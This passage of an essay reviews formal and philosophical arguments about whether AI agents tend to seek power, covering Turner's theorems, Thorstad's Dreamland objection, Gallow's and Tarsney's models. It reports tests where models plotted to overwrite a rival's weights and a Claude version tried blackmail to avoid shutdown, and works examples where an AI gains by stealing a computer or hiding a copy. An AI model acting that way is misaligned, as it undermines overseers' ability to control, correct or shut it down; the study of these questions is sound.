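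This definition does not include matter, energy, money or other people, so an agent alone in its world can have a great deal of power in this sense. Resources matter only if they let the agent reach states it otherwise couldn't.

The definition also assumes the agent always finds the best course of action. As Turner and colleagues admit, this implies that anyone choosing a lottery ticket has the power to win. In one of their examples, the left path leads to two end states and the right path to three, but reaching two of those three requires one exact action out of an astronomical number. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the right path has a power of 3/4 and the left path 2/3. An agent that can't find the two hidden states would average only 1/2 on the right, so it would do better on the left. Turner and colleagues therefore propose a second version of the definition, based on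 the best policy the agent knows.

### What "most reward functions" means

Bostrom wrote of "a wide range of final goals" without saying how to count goals. Turner and colleagues count them by permutation, which means shuffling the rewards among the states. Suppose a robot must choose between shutting down, which is a single end state, and entering a room from which it can reach three others. It maximizes its long-run average reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, to the four end states. The 10 falls on shutdown in six of these and on one of the room's end states in the other 18, so staying on is best in those 18. The count is the same for any four different rewards.

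Turner and colleagues say that most reward functions favour one option over another when, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the first option as favour the second. They prove that, under certain conditions on the environment's structure, most reward functions favour keeping options open. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's scoring.

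Turner and colleagues show that the best policy does not have to seek power. In one of their examples, an agent can take a road straight to a place with two end states, or a road to a junction from which it can reach the same two or a third. When rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, the junction has more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But the third end state is the best of the three only a third of the time. The rest of the time, the agent should take the direct road because the junction is a detour.

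The theorems do not mention resources, but Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents who care nearly as much about the distant future as about the present will tend to accumulate resources, "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking agents tend to disempower others. An agent may even have to leave resources alone to keep its options open, if people would switch it off for seizing them.

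### Dreamland

Thorstad tests the shutdown result by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states in which the agent only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave it.

If Dreamland has five states and the alternative is the room with three end states, then with uniform rewards, entering Dreamland has a power of 5/6, against 3/4 for the room. The highest of the eight rewards is in Dreamland in five of every eight permutations. The argument that most agents would avoid shutdown therefore also implies that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there for ever, even though a machine there is as harmless to us as one that is switched off.

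Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive options. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make them harmless. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the dreams are much the same and value them similarly. But then Turner and colleagues could no longer count states to predict what the agent will do, which is how they reached the result about shutdown.

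Designers probably couldn't rely on Dreamland. It has to offer more outcomes than the agent could reach awake, which is easy when there are only three end states but much harder when the agent could build its own computers. The other half of the objection is stronger. If the agent treats the five dreams as one outcome, the count goes back to 18 out of 24 in favour of the room. But if the agent also doesn't care which of the room's three end states it reaches, only two outcomes remain and the count is even. The result depends on which differences between states matter to the agent, and we can't know that without knowing something about its goals.

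In the 2026 paper that separates usefulness from pursuit, Thorstad adds that we learn little about how an agent will behave by shuffling its values. He imagines meeting an old lady he could help, rob, blackmail or murder, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping her is the best option in only six of the 24 ways of assigning these numbers to the outcomes. It doesn't follow that he is likely to commit a crime, or even that he is lucky not to want to, because his upbringing did not give him his values at random.

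Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They note that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Even so, they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also warn that their results cover only optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and do not prove that superintelligent AI systems would seek power.

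A sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drops some of these restrictions and considers agents that choose optimally, at random or after learning from their environment. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, they speculate that different reward settings would train different internal goals into a system, and that most settings would therefore produce one that tends to seek power. Thorstad replies that the formal results don't establish this, so it needs its own argument. His own confidence also depends on an assumption outside the model. In his 2026 paper, he expects a superintelligent agent to have learned enough about morality to see that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, but the agent would also have to care which is better.

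## Philosophers separate the claims, 2023 to 2026

An agent can benefit from having a resource without having good reason to go and get it. Suppose an AI system has a 90% chance of finishing its task, and an extra computer would raise this to 95%. If it takes the computer, though, there is a 10% risk that the owner will notice and shut it down before it finishes. Its chance of success is then

$$(1-0.10)\times 0.95=0.855$$

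which is worse than the 0.90 it has if it leaves the computer alone.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Dmitri Gallow argues that Bostrom overlooked this difference. Bostrom's thesis begins with what would be useful to an agent and ends with what agents are likely to pursue, and only the word "implying" connects the two. Gallow uses himself as a counterexample. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to pursue it because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail.

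Some people told Gallow that a superintelligence could acquire resources at much lower cost. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so they are making an assumption about its desires that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't justify. This seems right about time and effort but not about risk, because a system that is better at stealing is less likely to fail, whatever it wants. In the example, the system should take the computer once the risk of shutdown falls below about 5.3%.

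Thorstad adds a different reason for an agent to hold back. He says he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. The money would be useful, but he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Such concerns might restrain a system with several goals, if respect for other people is among them, but they wouldn't restrain Omohundro's chess robot, which cares only about chess.

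### Thorstad's third claim

Thorstad calls the claim about usefulness Goal Realization and the claim about what agents would pursue Goal Pursuit. A third claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents would pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with catastrophic results.

An argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which doesn't follow from the other two claims. Thorstad, for example, pursues money in the sense that he hopes his employer will pay him every month. Far fewer people would rob a bank to get it, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity. He thinks people don't seek such control partly because most find it unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail.

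The usual argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that developers will build misaligned systems, meaning systems with goals people don't want them to have. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. For the argument to work, the systems must care far too little about disempowering people, or value something else so much that it outweighs any harm to people.

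Experiments have produced misaligned agents, but Thorstad thinks these agents fall well short of this. One agent, rewarded when few tomatoes looked dry, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. He expects systems that understand more to make fewer such mistakes. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said it would not and explained why.

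The refusal is weak evidence, because a system can recognize that a plan is wrong and still carry it out. In a reply to critics of their paper on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite tests in which leading models behaved badly. One plotted to replace a competing model's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) with its own. A version of Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. Neither act comes close to disempowering humanity, but neither is easily explained by the system being too simple to understand what people wanted.

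### Two ways to define power

Gallow raises a dilemma for anyone who restates the argument in terms of power. If power means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition. But birthday candles are useful in the same sense if an agent can have them without giving anything up, and nobody concludes that superintelligent robots will use them. We also can't tell whether an agent would have to take this kind of power from us unless we know its ends.

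If power means having more options, it isn't clear that more power is always useful. A long menu takes longer to read, so a diner may reasonably prefer a short one that somebody else has chosen. Having more options than other people can also cause resentment. A fast computer might read the long menu without difficulty, but people would still be suspicious of a robot with keys to every building in town.

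*Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) also challenges the assumption that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have a world model, or internal representation of how the world works, that resembles ours. If its model differs from ours, an AGI might not see the things we call power as useful.

### Desires drawn at random

Gallow then tests Bostrom's thesis with a mathematical model. He calls each way things might turn out a world, and assigns it a random number for how much the agent wants it. The numbers are independent of one another, have the same average for every world, and are as likely to fall above that average as below it. A world includes the agent's own actions, so an agent that wants to calculate pi might dislike a world in which it stops calculating to dismantle humanity.

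A choice counts as convergent if the agent picks it from $n$ options with a probability above $1/n$. This is a weak requirement, since an 11% chance is enough when there are ten options. Even so, Gallow proves that the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, so neither is convergent when they are the only choices. With three or more options, he finds three biases.

The agent tends to prefer options that leave less to chance. Suppose one option leads to a known world, while each of two others leads to one of two worlds, decided by a coin toss. If the worlds' values are random numbers that follow a bell curve, the known world is the best option about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32%. The value of a coin toss is the average of two worlds' values, so it is less often very high or very low, and the best of several options is usually one with a very high value.

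The agent also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it can either keep them and later choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that would make it choose the first prize. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two outcomes instead of just one. If the values it assigns to the three outcomes follow the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two thirds of the time. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this item on Bostrom's list, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

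Finally, the agent tends to prefer options that allow more choices later. For example, suppose an agent is offered five prizes, one a day, and each day must either take that day's prize and stop or wait for the next. It should take the first prize only if it is the best of the five, so it passes up the first prize 80% of the time.

Gallow finds that this last bias does not create a general bias towards survival or resources. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing allows more choices later, so an agent that commits to a plan at the start is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. Resources might give an agent more choices in one situation and fewer in another. Even killing off humanity might leave an agent with fewer choices,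 because people force it to make decisions.

Gallow also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. Still, as Tarsney points out, a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow's own result is a 50% chance for an agent with random desires and a plain choice between seeking power and not seeking it.

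### The missing upgrade

Gallow posted a draft in 2023, and a reader objected in the discussion under *Instrumental Convergence?* that none of his models contained an action resembling resource acquisition. The reader proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers, which an agent has a million steps to change. At each step, the agent can either move one number up or down by 0.01 or improve its technology, which increases the size of each later move to 0.1. No outcome depends on chance, and the upgrade doesn't increase the number of actions available, so neither of Gallow's relevant biases applies.

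To illustrate the objection, suppose an agent can change a number over ten steps. Ten small upward moves raise it by 0.1, while an upgrade followed by nine large upward moves raises it by 0.9. An agent that wants a high number prefers the plan with the upgrade, and one that wants a low number prefers the ten small moves because they raise it less. So neither plan is more popular, as Gallow proved. But the second agent's best plan is to upgrade and then lower the number by 0.9. Both agents should therefore begin with the upgrade, and we miss this if we compare only two complete plans at a time.

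Gallow replied that two biases might conflict in such cases. If an early action opens up more choices, more plans begin with it, but those plans may also be less predictable. He had no idea which bias would be stronger. To remove both biases, the reader then specified that the example involved no chance and a fixed number of actions.

I think the dispute comes down to Gallow's assumption that each world's number is independent of the others.

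On that assumption, an agent might love a world where the number is 0.90 and hate one where it is 0.89, so larger moves would not be generally useful to it. If the upgrade were available only at the start of the reader's game, it would be the best first action one time in 2,001, the same as each of the 2,000 small moves. The reader assumed instead that agents value similar worlds similarly. That is more realistic, since an agent that wants a thousand paperclips is unlikely to strongly dislike getting 999.

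But it is also an assumption about the agent's goals, and Gallow had challenged his critics to propose another way of assigning probabilities to goals. One commenter answered that the only non-arbitrary way is to look at the goals that actual training produces. Turner (2026), in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, likewise argues that predicting bad outcomes from AI requires taking a stance on how AI systems will tend to select plans. He doesn't conclude that advanced AI would be safe.

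Cappelen and colleagues accept that some traditional arguments may fail if we know nothing about a system's goals, but they suggest assuming more about its surroundings. For example, developers might constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better ones. Suppose the system in the opening example has a 30% chance of being replaced before it finishes, and could use the extra computer to hide a copy that nobody would replace. Its chance of success is now 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 if it leaves the computer alone, and still 0.855 if it takes it. The theft is now worthwhile, although the system's goal hasn't changed.

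### Tarsney's definition of power

Tarsney thinks Bostrom's thesis contains some truth, and tries to prove it with fewer assumptions than the earlier theorems, which Thorstad criticized in 2024. He describes each plan by the probabilities of its possible outcomes, which decision theorists call a lottery, and defines an agent's power as the set of lotteries it can bring about. This definition doesn't depend on the agent's goals, so we can compare the power it would have in two positions without knowing them.

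Like Gallow, Tarsney draws the agent's utilities at random, but he doesn't require them to be independent. He favours no outcome in advance and rules out only the utility function of complete indifference. He then compares positions in several ways, the simplest being inclusion and interiority.

Under inclusion, a position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. Suppose one position lets the agent guarantee either of two outcomes, and a second lets it guarantee either of those or one more. If the agent never values two outcomes equally, the extra outcome is its favourite a third of the time, and it chooses the second position. Otherwise the positions are equally good and it picks at random, so it chooses the second position two thirds of the time overall.

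Interiority is a stronger condition. It requires the new set of lotteries to surround the old one, so that the agent can improve on its old position whatever it wants. Suppose there are three outcomes, and the agent can now give any one of them a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the other two. With more computing power, it could give its chosen outcome 3/5 and the others 1/5 each. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes would prefer the second position.

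Gallow might call this trivial, but Tarsney points out that such an agent would also run some risk to reach the better position. Take an agent that wants only one outcome, and suppose that a failed attempt would leave it with no chance of getting it. The attempt is worthwhile if the risk of failure, $p$, satisfies

$$(1-p)\times\tfrac{3}{5}>\tfrac{1}{2}$$

so it would accept a risk of up to one in six. An agent equally happy with two of the outcomes would go from 3/4 to 4/5, and would accept a risk of only one in sixteen. Both have reason to seek the computing power if the risk is small enough, but we can't say how small without knowing what they want.

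Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power increase an agent's power in the sense of interiority, because they help with almost any end. He admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization". An agent that spends a day acquiring energy can't spend that day on something else. Most real choices close off some possibilities, so interiority will rarely hold exactly. Tarsney thinks it may still be a useful approximation, just as it is useful to know that free information never makes an expected utility maximizer worse off, even though information is almost never free.

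Tarsney's agents also care only about outcomes, so they don't share Thorstad's moral objection to robbing a bank. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be drawn to seeking power as to be averse to it, so agents may still tend to seek power overall. That seems reasonable for an agent chosen at random, but developers can try to train real agents to be averse to seeking power.

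### Why power has no complete ranking

Tarsney proves that his assumptions are too weak to allow a single measure of power that predicts which of any two positions a random agent would be more likely to choose. For example, suppose two options have the same three possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent remove one outcome and leaves the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. Option B lets the agent give one outcome a probability of 3/5 and leaves the other two with 1/5 each.

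An agent content with either of two outcomes prefers A, where it can remove the third and be certain of satisfaction, while B gives it a chance of only 4/5. An agent that wants just one outcome prefers B, which gives it 3/5 against 1/2. To see where the preference changes, give the best outcome a utility of 1, the worst 0 and the middle one $x$. Then

$$EU(A)=\frac{1+x}{2},\qquad EU(B)=\frac{3+x}{5}$$

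and A is better whenever $x$ is above 1/3. If each utility is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, two thirds of agents choose A. If most agents care about one outcome and very little about the rest, most choose B. Tarsney's assumptions allow either.

The same problem arises with resources. A defensive wall is more like A, because it protects an agent from the worst outcomes, and a machine built for a single purpose is more like B. Bostrom's 32-paperclip agent might want the wall, while an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible might want the machine. Unless we know which kind of agent it is, we can't say which resource gives it more power in a sense that would predict its choice.

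### Absolute power and pizza

The problem largely disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better than that, whatever the agent wants. Absolute power may be impossible in practice, but an agent would find it almost as attractive to come close.

How much an agent would risk for it still depends on what the agent already has. Suppose that a failed attempt would leave the agent with nothing it wants. If the agent has option B and wants only one outcome, an attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 60%. If it has option A and is content with either of two outcomes, it is already certain to be satisfied and has no reason to try.

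Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, a position much like that of Bostrom's singleton. It may not be very informative about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for that much power. Seeking power there is usually risky, and an agent that does so can lose other things it might want, such as a quiet private life.

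One agent's power in Tarsney's sense doesn't have to come at the expense of anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would go along. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney expects one agent's power to come at least partly at the expense of others' when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power would also have reason to disempower others.
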